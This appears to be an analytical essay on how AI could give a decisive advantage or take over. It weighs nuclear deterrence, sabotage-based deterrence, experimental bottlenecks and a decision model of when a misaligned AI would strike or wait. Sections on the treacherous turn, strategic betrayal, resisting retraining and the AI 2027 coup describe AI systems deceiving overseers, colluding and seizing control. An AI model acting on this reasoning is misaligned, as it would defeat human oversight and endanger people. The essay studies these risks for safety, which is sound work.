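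A leader whose AI does twice as much valuable work per chip as its rivals' AI can outbid them for chips and still make a profit, although the competition might slow it down. The extra chips help it train an even better AI. Its success could also attract the best researchers and the most investment. A government that built its defences around one company's AI would find it expensive to switch and would have a reason to protect that company. The government might also choose the winner. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the United States to centralise AI research to avoid duplicated work in his influential 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*.

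Data seems to matter less, although in theory a popular product brings in more data, which improves the product. When FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared the leading AI companies, it found Anthropic ahead on model quality even though it had by far the least access to data.

By late 2026, no company had a large lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. In March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. These are Elo-style ratings, so the gap implies that voters would prefer the top-rated company's model to the fourth-rated company's about 53 per cent of the time.

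The ranking of the leading AI companies also depends on who is judging. In early November, Souissi (2026) put Google first on one index with 60 points and Anthropic second with 59, in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. Later that month, Parekh (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI identical model scores in *AI* and called the frontier a two-horse race between them. Eight days later, Pejic (2026) used the same phrase in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* but thought OpenAI was in financial trouble.

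The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. It also finds that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones. For a seven-month lead to be worth 30 years, the gap would have to stay at seven months while progress became about 50 times as fast, compared with the doubling METR estimated for Anthropic.

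These comparisons are fairly strong evidence against a decisive lead today, but they would give poor warning of a future one because they mostly cover released models. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff and keep their best work to themselves, and such a lead would not appear in a public ranking.

### Nuclear weapons

A large technological lead might still not bring control over a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military capability leapt forward very rapidly and the new capability could defeat nuclear deterrence. The leap would have to be rapid because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it.

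Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. In November 2025, Luisa Rodriguez discussed this with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia can always threaten to escalate.

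Lalwani listed three ways to remove this threat: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut its leaders off from them, or build defences that stop the missiles. AI could plausibly help with each. For example, it could search satellite images for mobile missile launchers much faster than human analysts can. Submarines are far harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The rival can also respond with decoys, jamming and other measures, many of which are cheap.

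Suppose an AI nevertheless told a president that a first strike would be 95 per cent effective. If that meant destroying 95 per cent of an arsenal of 500 warheads, 25 would survive. If it meant a 95 per cent chance of destroying every warhead, the president would be accepting a one-in-twenty risk of nuclear retaliation. If it meant a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, independently, the chance of destroying a whole fleet of ten would be only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody could test the strike in advance, so the president would have to trust the AI's estimate.

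A government might hold back even if it expected to win. Some American military leaders advocated a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no practical way to retaliate, but Pimpale recounts that President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. Military superiority also doesn't guarantee political control. Winter-Levy gives the examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority.

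A very fast takeoff weakens this argument, because one side could gain new capabilities before the other had time to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks this could be dangerous, especially if the breakthrough were in analysing intelligence that a country already collects. A rival might not notice that, whereas it would much more easily see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences. With a modest lead and gradual progress, rivals would have more time to notice and respond, so deterrence is a stronger objection to this view than to the view that superintelligence could arrive within months.

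*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Even if he is right, a race would not be safe. The paper warns that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

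### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would happen while the AI was still under development. Because every state would expect this, none would have much to gain from trying.

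The threatened response could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on the project. The threat is currently credible because, as Pimpale notes, advanced AI projects are vulnerable to cyber and physical attacks.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. A rival that underestimated a project would act too late, and one that overestimated it might start a war over an ordinary data centre. Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would probably be impossible to keep secret. Both can be right, because satellite photographs can reveal a data centre but not how capable the AI inside it is. Progress is even harder to observe if the improvements are in software and need no new buildings.

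Deciding when to act is also difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* examines what would have to change for the scheme to work as deterrence. It discusses an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky for an international moratorium, backed by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Such enforcement assumes that progress reaches some level that other countries can detect and interrupt in time. A modest lead that grows gradually may never produce an obvious moment to act, since each step could look like ordinary commercial competition.

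Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that better protection of projects could stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks from working. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They add that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to turn this temptation into a stable system of deterrence. This is a good reason to expect resistance to an open bid for dominance. It is weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage would prevent the bid, because deterrence also requires each side to judge the other's progress and intentions correctly.

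### Dominance by people or by the AI

Most of these arguments are about a state or company that uses AI to dominate others, not a misaligned AI that takes control for itself. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect a state to win and people who expect humanity to lose control largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to build superintelligence because it could defeat a great power's military should also accept that losing control of it would threaten the country that built it.

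The conversion of months into years also applies to an AI that secretly controlled the leading project, because the AI would inherit the project's lead. It would also avoid most of the cost of secrecy, since the company could keep selling its products.

The close race between companies, which makes it hard for any one of them to dominate the others, is less reassuring in this case. In the discussion of his 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AIs from several projects joining forces in something like a coup. Competition would help only if some of the AIs sided with people, or at least refused to cooperate with one another.

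Nuclear deterrence applies only partly to a misaligned AI. Retaliation threatens a government with the loss of its cities and people, and the AI might care about neither. It would still have reason to fear losing the power stations and chip factories it depended on, at least until it could rebuild them without human labour. But if it gained control of a nuclear-armed country by quietly influencing the government, other countries might see no attack to retaliate against.

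Sabotage carries over better, because disabling a data centre stops the project whether the danger comes from its owners or from its AI. But it would have to happen before the AI could run elsewhere, and rivals worried only about each other might not realise that the AI was the threat. If they did, the country that owned the project would have the same reason to stop it as its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think that, for this reason, informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, provided that each could verify that the others were holding back.

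## The view that experiments and institutions set the pace

A company or country with a large lead in AI, or an AI that had secretly taken control of one, would still have to turn that lead into power over the physical world. Some researchers think this would be slow however intelligent the AI was. New physical technology needs experiments, which take time, and any agent can act only through the machines, accounts and people it has access to.

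### Why experiments take time

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of Archimedes, who anticipated parts of calculus in the third century BC but could not have worked out the theory of relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the nineteenth-century experiments on light that prompted the theory. A superintelligent AI would start with far more knowledge, but it would be limited in the same way by what nobody has discovered yet.

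An answer reached by reasoning still has to be tested, which can take years. Luuk gives an example from drug research. Chemists need days or weeks to make a promising molecule, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. A brilliant chemist might choose the right molecule the first time but would still have to wait to see whether patients developed side effects. The Higgs boson, an elementary particle, is a weaker example. Physicists predicted it in 1964 and detected it in 2012, but much of the wait went into building a powerful enough accelerator, and a more determined society could have built one sooner.

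The same problem may limit an AI's own skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research isn't enough to bring superintelligence shortly afterwards, because getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. Reed adds that in most cases the data doesn't exist, and that simulations can't replace it, partly because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of this debate, mentions a fault that showed up in real use, when a group of Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot one night and honked incessantly at one another.

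If Reed is right, an AI that beats people at virtually everything is further off than the fastest forecasts suggest. But an AI wouldn't need every skill to gain dominance. Being far better than people at software and engineering might be enough, and software is the field where practice takes the fewest resources.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that institutions set the pace is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

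Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. They also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

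On this view, an AI that redesigned itself would still face the same regulators, contracts and untrained staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore gave little attention in 2025 to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

That exception has since become more prominent. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. In a shorter note, Narayanan predicts that people will remain a bottleneck because they do the essential work that nobody can specify as a task. He thinks this bottleneck helps keep them in control, and that control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI on its own. He doesn't think AI is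 close to that point. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. So the two sides now differ less about whether a closed loop would be dangerous than about how soon one could exist.

*The real AI deploys itself* objects more directly, arguing that although these frictions will slow AI for the foreseeable future, a sufficiently capable AI could overcome them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many of the barriers would be harder for more capable AI to overcome than people assume. Which is right probably depends on the barrier. If a hospital is slow to adopt AI because nobody has time to connect it to the records system, a capable AI could do that work itself. If the hospital is waiting for a regulator to approve the product, the AI can prepare the application but can't lawfully grant it.

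An AI that wanted to take over might not wait for approval. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on safety rests mainly on other grounds, such as society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that AI will take time to transform the economy, but much weaker evidence that a hostile AI would take time to do damage. It does limit how many factories, power stations and weapons AI is already running when a takeover attempt begins.

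### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk brings the arguments about experiments and access together. Luuk defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access, and scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1. The agent's competence, meaning its ability to affect the world, is then:

competence = IKC + KC + C

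The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers what an agent can do through authority alone. An AI with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.1 gets 0.3 in total. An agent with no intelligence but full knowledge and control gets 2.

Luuk calls the formula an accounting device rather than a measured law. Every term contains C, so the formula makes control decisive by assumption. It also takes the amount of control as given, whereas people who fear a fast takeover expect a superintelligent AI to acquire more control. Luuk deals with that possibility in T4, the fourth of the six conditions for fast catastrophic supremacy.

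| Condition | What a fast catastrophe needs | What would prevent or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent AI exists | Nobody has built one |
| T2 | The AI already knows enough (T2a) | It lacks essential knowledge (T2b) |
| T3 | If it lacks knowledge, it gets it fast (T3a) | Getting it takes months or years (T3b) |
| T4 | It turns knowledge into control fast (T4a) | Approvals and access limits make this slow (T4b) |
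| T5 | Its knowledge and control suffice for catastrophe | One of them falls short |
| T6 | It misuses them at once (T6a) | It misuses them later (T6b) or never (T6c) |

The whole condition is:

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

The "or" matters because an AI that already knows enough can skip the search for new knowledge. Luuk describes three routes to catastrophe:

- **A dangerous system already in place.** Something capable of causing a catastrophe exists, and only a narrow set of permissions keeps the AI from using it. The AI needs access more than it needs discoveries.
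- **A purely digital path.** The AI lacks some knowledge but can get it by trial and error at computer speed, and no independent check stops it from using what it learns.
- **Physical innovation.** The AI must invent something new and test it in the physical world. Luuk argues that T3a fails here, so the route may still lead to catastrophe but can't do so fast.

The argument from experiments therefore blocks only the route through physical innovation. Whether the other two routes work depends entirely on how hard it is to gain control. The conditions are also sufficient rather than necessary, and Luuk notes that a catastrophe could happen by accident or over a longer period.

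### How much faster would a better researcher be?

To put a number on the value of intelligence, Luuk treats it as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. Write s for this skill and r for the share of available hypotheses that are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. With probability s, the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test pays off is therefore s + (1 − s)r. Dividing this chance for a better researcher (s₁) by the chance for a worse one (s₂) gives the speedup:

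M = [s₁ + (1 − s₁)r] / [s₂ + (1 − s₂)r]

For s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8.

| Productive share (r) | Tests per success, s = 0.9 | Tests per success, s = 0.1 | Speedup (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 1.11 | 10 | 9 |

The speedup never exceeds 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. It rises as productive hypotheses get rarer, but only because the worse researcher wastes more tests, while the better one needs about 1.1 tests per success throughout.

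Luuk calls this the fast-takeoff dilemma. A superintelligent AI has a large advantage mainly on hard problems, where it still has to wait for its own tests. Suppose a new technology needs 20 successes in a row, each test takes a month, and 1 hypothesis in 100 is productive. The better researcher needs about 22 months and the worse one about 15 years. Twenty-two months is much too slow for a takeover within weeks, but finishing 13 years before everyone else might well give the kind of decisive advantage Kokotajlo describes. The dilemma therefore counts more against sudden dominance than against dominance within a few years.

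The ceiling also depends on human researchers' s, which nobody has measured. Luuk chose 0.1, but if it were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. The ceiling is independent of the task's difficulty, as Luuk says, only if s₂ stays fixed. People are probably worse at spotting good hypotheses in fields they barely understand, so a superintelligent AI's advantage there could be much larger.

### The simulation

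Luuk then tested these ideas in a computer simulation. An agent faces 100 potentially useful hypotheses. It has already confirmed some of them and can test the others only after confirming the ones they build on. In every scenario but the easiest, three or nine worthless hypotheses are mixed in for each potentially useful one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses also require authorization, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one.

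Luuk ran each of the six scenarios 100 times at each of five skill levels and recorded how long the agent took to make all the progress it could.

| Scenario | Time, s = 0.1 | Time, s = 0.9 | Time, perfect chooser | Speedup from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge exists, no worthless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge exists, many worthless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
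| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even a perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap of about 96 times mostly reproduces Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, so it isn't strong support for the argument from experiments.

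The authorization results are more informative. In the digital domain, authorization cuts the skilled agent's speedup over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8. The skilled agent puts off the slow steps until it has done everything else, and then has to wait for them. Luuk concludes that such steps slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. That is true of the ratio, but authorization adds less time for the skilled agent (41 units) than for the ordinary agent (56). The skilled agent also finishes sooner with authorization (51.5) than the ordinary agent does without it (90.3). However, the simulation may understate what institutions can do, because every request in it eventually succeeds, while a real official can refuse.

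The figures give some reason to doubt Luuk's advice to restrict control and knowledge rather than limit intelligence. In the physical domain, authorization makes the skilled agent take about twice as long, whereas reducing its skill to 0.1 makes it take about nine times as long. Luuk argues that nobody could reduce an AI's intelligence in the middle of a fast takeoff, and that in a slow one, restrictions on control and knowledge would have time to work. A less intelligent AI would also be less useful, so companies would resist building it.

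### Could an AI avoid the wait?

The ceiling of 9 follows from defining intelligence as choosing among fixed tests, but a real researcher can also design better tests. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemical compounds has a desired effect. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If a laboratory can mix hundreds of compounds together and test the mixture, it can rule out half the candidates each time and find the right one in ten tests. This design needs about 50 times fewer tests, even if the researcher is no better at guessing which compound works.

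Luuk argues that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers. The example shows that this isn't generally true, because the ceiling assumes that each test settles one hypothesis. Luuk's stronger argument is that a new method takes time to develop and check before anyone can use it. But Luuk accepts that better instruments could make every later test much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

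An AI could also run many tests at once. With 1,000 laboratories, it could test all 1,000 compounds in the time that one test takes. Running tests in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last. If a technology needs ten discoveries in sequence and each takes a month to confirm, the project takes at least ten months, however many laboratories work on it. Luuk adds that experiments on this scale require money, equipment and permission, so the AI would need a good deal of control before it began.

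Simulation could replace some experiments. Engineers already use it to study airflow over a wing, because they understand the physics well. It works less well where researchers don't know the rules, as with a new drug's effects on the whole body, and discoveries in those areas are the most likely to need real tests.

The time needed to train each new AI also limits the intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrinks to almost zero. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so progress could still be fast even if the most extreme case is ruled out.

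The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questions how much new technology an AI would need. People chose today's production methods because they are cheap, and an AI could use simpler ones. His example is chipmaking. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits using machines that are extraordinarily hard to build. Electron-beam lithography draws finer patterns with much simpler machines, but it is too slow for ordinary mass production. An AI that didn't have to compete on price could fill warehouses with millions of these machines.

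This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would have to repeat the whole history of industrial research, but a weaker argument for speed, since somebody or something has to build the warehouses. Byrnes himself expects it would take a long time before AI could run a chip supply chain alone, but he thinks an AI that had already removed the threat people posed to it could safely wait.

### Gaining control without new technology

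A fast takeover would therefore probably have to rely on existing technology, and on computers and people more than on laboratories. Luuk agrees that the digital path is the weak point of the argument. Restrictions on control can't stop an AI that gets past them and acts before anyone responds, as it might in a financial system that moves money at machine speed. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and a superintelligent AI is bound to find it, then restricting control is futile and only the AI's goals matter. But Luuk doubts this premise, because the AI would also need access to the flaw and time to exploit it before people reacted.

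Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about defence. Their 2026 follow-up notes that tools for finding software flaws at superhuman scale have been freely available for years, and that defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. But they also recall that early computer worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a brief period, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Victims of ordinary cybercrime can usually recover, but even a brief period is a serious problem if the attacker can use it to gain lasting control.

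An AI could also try to gain control through people. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI could acquire money, computers and human helpers within days or weeks. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and only loosely on intelligence. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical AIs could cooperate without first winning one another's trust, and could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. Patel's argument is strongest against the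 idea of an isolated genius gaining power, but an AI that can copy itself wouldn't be isolated for long.

How much an AI could gain through persuasion is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. LeCun, in the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, expects people's own AI assistants to block such attempts as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Luuk's defence doesn't depend on either forecast, because deceiving one person isn't enough if a dangerous action needs approval from several people who check the request independently.

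Luuk recommends extending this principle to digital systems by putting "physics in the loop", for example with physical keys and mandatory waiting periods for the most dangerous actions. These measures would restore some of the delay that physical experiments impose naturally. They would also slow legitimate work, and Luuk warns that companies have a commercial incentive to give AI broad powers and remove the approval steps that slow it down.

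## Why an AI that knows its limits might wait

If taking control is slow and can fail, a misaligned AI has to choose when to try. To choose well, it has to estimate its chance of success, and that estimate depends on how well it can judge its own abilities.

### The threshold for trying

Let p be the AI's chance of success, r what it gains by succeeding and c what it loses by failing, and count doing nothing as zero. On average, an attempt is worth:

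pr − (1 − p)c

This is positive only if:

p > c/(r + c)

If an AI would lose as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. But it would probably lose much more by failing, because people might shut it down for good. If the loss is nine times the gain (r = 1 and c = 9), the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 0.9.

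Suppose the AI believes its chance of success is 0.92. It expects to gain 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2, so it goes ahead. If its true chance is 0.6, the attempt is actually worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, and the AI has made a terrible decision by its own standards. The attempt still succeeds six times in ten, so this mistake does little to protect people. The opposite mistake is safer for them, because an AI that believes its chance is 0.6 when it is really 0.92 will pass up an attempt that would probably have succeeded.

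Better self-knowledge would therefore prevent some attempts and prompt others. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its own abilities, so rash attempts are the more likely error for now.

An AI also needs to know how its chance of success varies between opportunities, not just its average. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth −9, and the AI will come across ten opportunities, with a 95 per cent chance of success in five and a 25 per cent chance in the rest. If it knows only the average, 60 per cent, it will never act. If it can tell the good opportunities from the bad ones, it will wait for a good one, which has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

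An AI deciding whether to act would need to consider its chance of ending up in control, which may be far lower than its chance of winning the first fight. It might be 99 per cent sure that its robot could overpower two guards but have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving what people did next. Its overall chance of ending up in control would then be about 10 per cent, however well it knew the robot's strength.

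### The price of waiting

An AI below the threshold today might be above it next year. Suppose failure is final, and the AI has a 60 per cent chance of success now but would have a 90 per cent chance in a year. Suppose also that it cares only about succeeding eventually, so losing the opportunity is as bad as trying and failing. If q is the chance of losing the opportunity during the year, waiting gives the AI a (1 − q) × 0.9 chance of success, which is better than 0.6 when q is below one third.

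Several things could raise q. Developers might retrain the AI and change its goals, or replace it with a newer model. People might discover what it was planning. A rival AI might act first or grow strong enough to stop it.

The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* focuses on the risk of retraining. If training replaces an AI's strange goal with another strange goal, people may not care about the difference, but the change is a disaster by the standards of the first goal. The post calls this "goal decay" and suggests that an AI would weigh it against its improving odds of success, which implies a best time to act. Waiting also carries risks unrelated to the AI's behaviour, such as its company firing the chief executive and then dropping the project. These risks are probably smaller than the risk from training, according to the post, but the AI could do less about them.

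The best time for the AI to act depends on the risk that it loses the opportunity while waiting. Suppose its chance of success is 60 per cent now, 90 per cent after one year, 96 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. The table shows its overall chance once that risk is included.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Act now | Wait 1 year | Wait 2 years | Wait 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
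| 1% | 60% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| 5% | 60% | 86% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 60% | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 54% | 35% | 21% |

The first year of waiting is worth a lot unless the risk is very high, but the last few percentage points are worth waiting for only if the AI's position is very secure.

An AI that prefers a missed opportunity to a failed attempt should be more willing to wait. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and a missed opportunity 0, so that acting now is worth 0.2 and acting in a year is worth 0.8 if the opportunity remains. Waiting is then better unless q, the chance of losing the opportunity during that year, is above 75 per cent.

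The AI would have to forecast all these figures, and if it overestimated its future growth, it might wait until it had lost its chance.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes the best-known case of this kind of waiting. In his scenario, driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents over the years as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment and let it out because it behaves better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. He warns that greater intelligence makes an AI safer while it is still dumb, but more dangerous once it is smart.

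Under the threshold rule, such a turn could be sudden even if nothing else changed suddenly. If the threshold were 0.9, an AI's best option would switch from cooperation to attack when its chance of success rose from 0.89 to 0.91, even though its goals were the same and its abilities almost the same.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "strategic betrayal" for the version in which the AI pretends to share people's aims until it no longer needs to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*, in which the two elder daughters profess extravagant love for their father while he is deciding who gets his kingdom. An AI that revealed its real goals while people could still modify it or shut it down would defeat its own purpose.

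Bostrom warns against treating this as the only version. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. In that case q hardly matters, because the successor could still pursue the goal. Another AI might never have pretended. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may be charming and useful for years, until it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

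If a misaligned AI would behave well while it was weak, good behaviour is poor evidence of safety. The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk to sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering doesn't count against God's existence because God may have reasons that people can't see. The comparison is fair if every misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned AI would certainly behave well for its first year, a year of good behaviour leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. If half of misaligned AIs would have given themselves away by then, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent. How much people can learn from an AI's record therefore depends on how well misaligned AIs judge when to stop behaving well.

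### What else the AI would weigh

The threshold rule leaves out how the AI feels about its alternatives and about what a takeover would involve. Carlsmith adds both in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In a later essay, he illustrates the framework with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system.

| Factor | What it means for an AI | The employee |
|---|---|---|
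| Satisfaction | How good its best option is if it doesn't try to take over | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it values having taken over | $10 million, but a life on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | She would have to lie and steal |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks a takeover is to work | About even |
| Failure aversion | How bad a failed attempt would be | The police might catch her |

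Ambition and failure aversion correspond roughly to r and c. The other two attitudes raise the threshold. If r = 1 and c = 9 as before, but the best peaceful option is worth 0.3 instead of zero and the AI's dislike of the necessary acts takes 0.3 off the value of success, the threshold rises from 0.9 to (9 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 + 9), or about 0.96. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of success would then no longer try.

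Carlsmith uses the framework to criticise the classic argument for AI takeover, which he thinks relies heavily on assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that is true, failure is so unlikely that its consequences hardly matter to the AI. The AI's inhibitions hardly matter either, because it can probably find a route that avoids anything it dislikes. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover attempt.

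Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really made one paperclip depends on this assumption. Carlsmith points out that a 1 per cent chance of the attempt ending with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan much less appealing. He finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would be in such a strong position after a fast takeoff.

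Patience also requires a goal that extends far enough into the future. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year, let alone one it waits two years to begin. Carlsmith thinks companies will want AIs with fairly long-term goals, such as helping a business grow over five years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the indefinite future. Training might still produce such an AI by accident.

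Under this framework, people can try to prevent an attempt by making success less likely, as a bank does by locking its vault, or by giving the AI stronger inhibitions and a better peaceful option. One reader of the 2024 post doubts that a better peaceful option would work, because a misaligned AI's values might overlap so little with people's that no such option would be worth much to it.

### The wait in *AI 2027*

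The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed story about an AI that waits. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned but doesn't try to leave the company, because people will let it design its successor as long as they trust it. Researchers notice warning signs, but a Chinese project is only two months behind, and the committee in charge votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and by December the world has a superintelligent AI.

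Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it makes itself indispensable to the government, and the point of no return passes at the end of the year, during an economic boom.

In 2028, Agent-5 directs the construction of factories in special economic zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the United States and China end their arms race by replacing their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1. Both old AIs were misaligned, and the new one serves a compromise between their goals. Everyone knows that the machines could overpower them, but people become more trusting with each week that passes without an attack. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of further expansion, Consensus-1 attacks and kills almost everyone.

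A note in the scenario explains why Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach, but a failed coup might stop it permanently, because in 2027 people still have nuclear weapons and greater physical power.

Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that the AI has little to lose by waiting while it builds a base that needs no human labour. The main risk is that people might take back control, which the AI in the story considers extremely unlikely. Lifland also mentioned a solar flare or an asteroid as possible reasons to hurry, but didn't give them much weight.

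If two years of building raised an AI's chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile only if the total risk of losing the opportunity over those two years was below about 9 per cent, or less than 5 per cent a year. Agent-5 and Consensus-1 meet this condition because they have already captured the institutions that might have stopped them.

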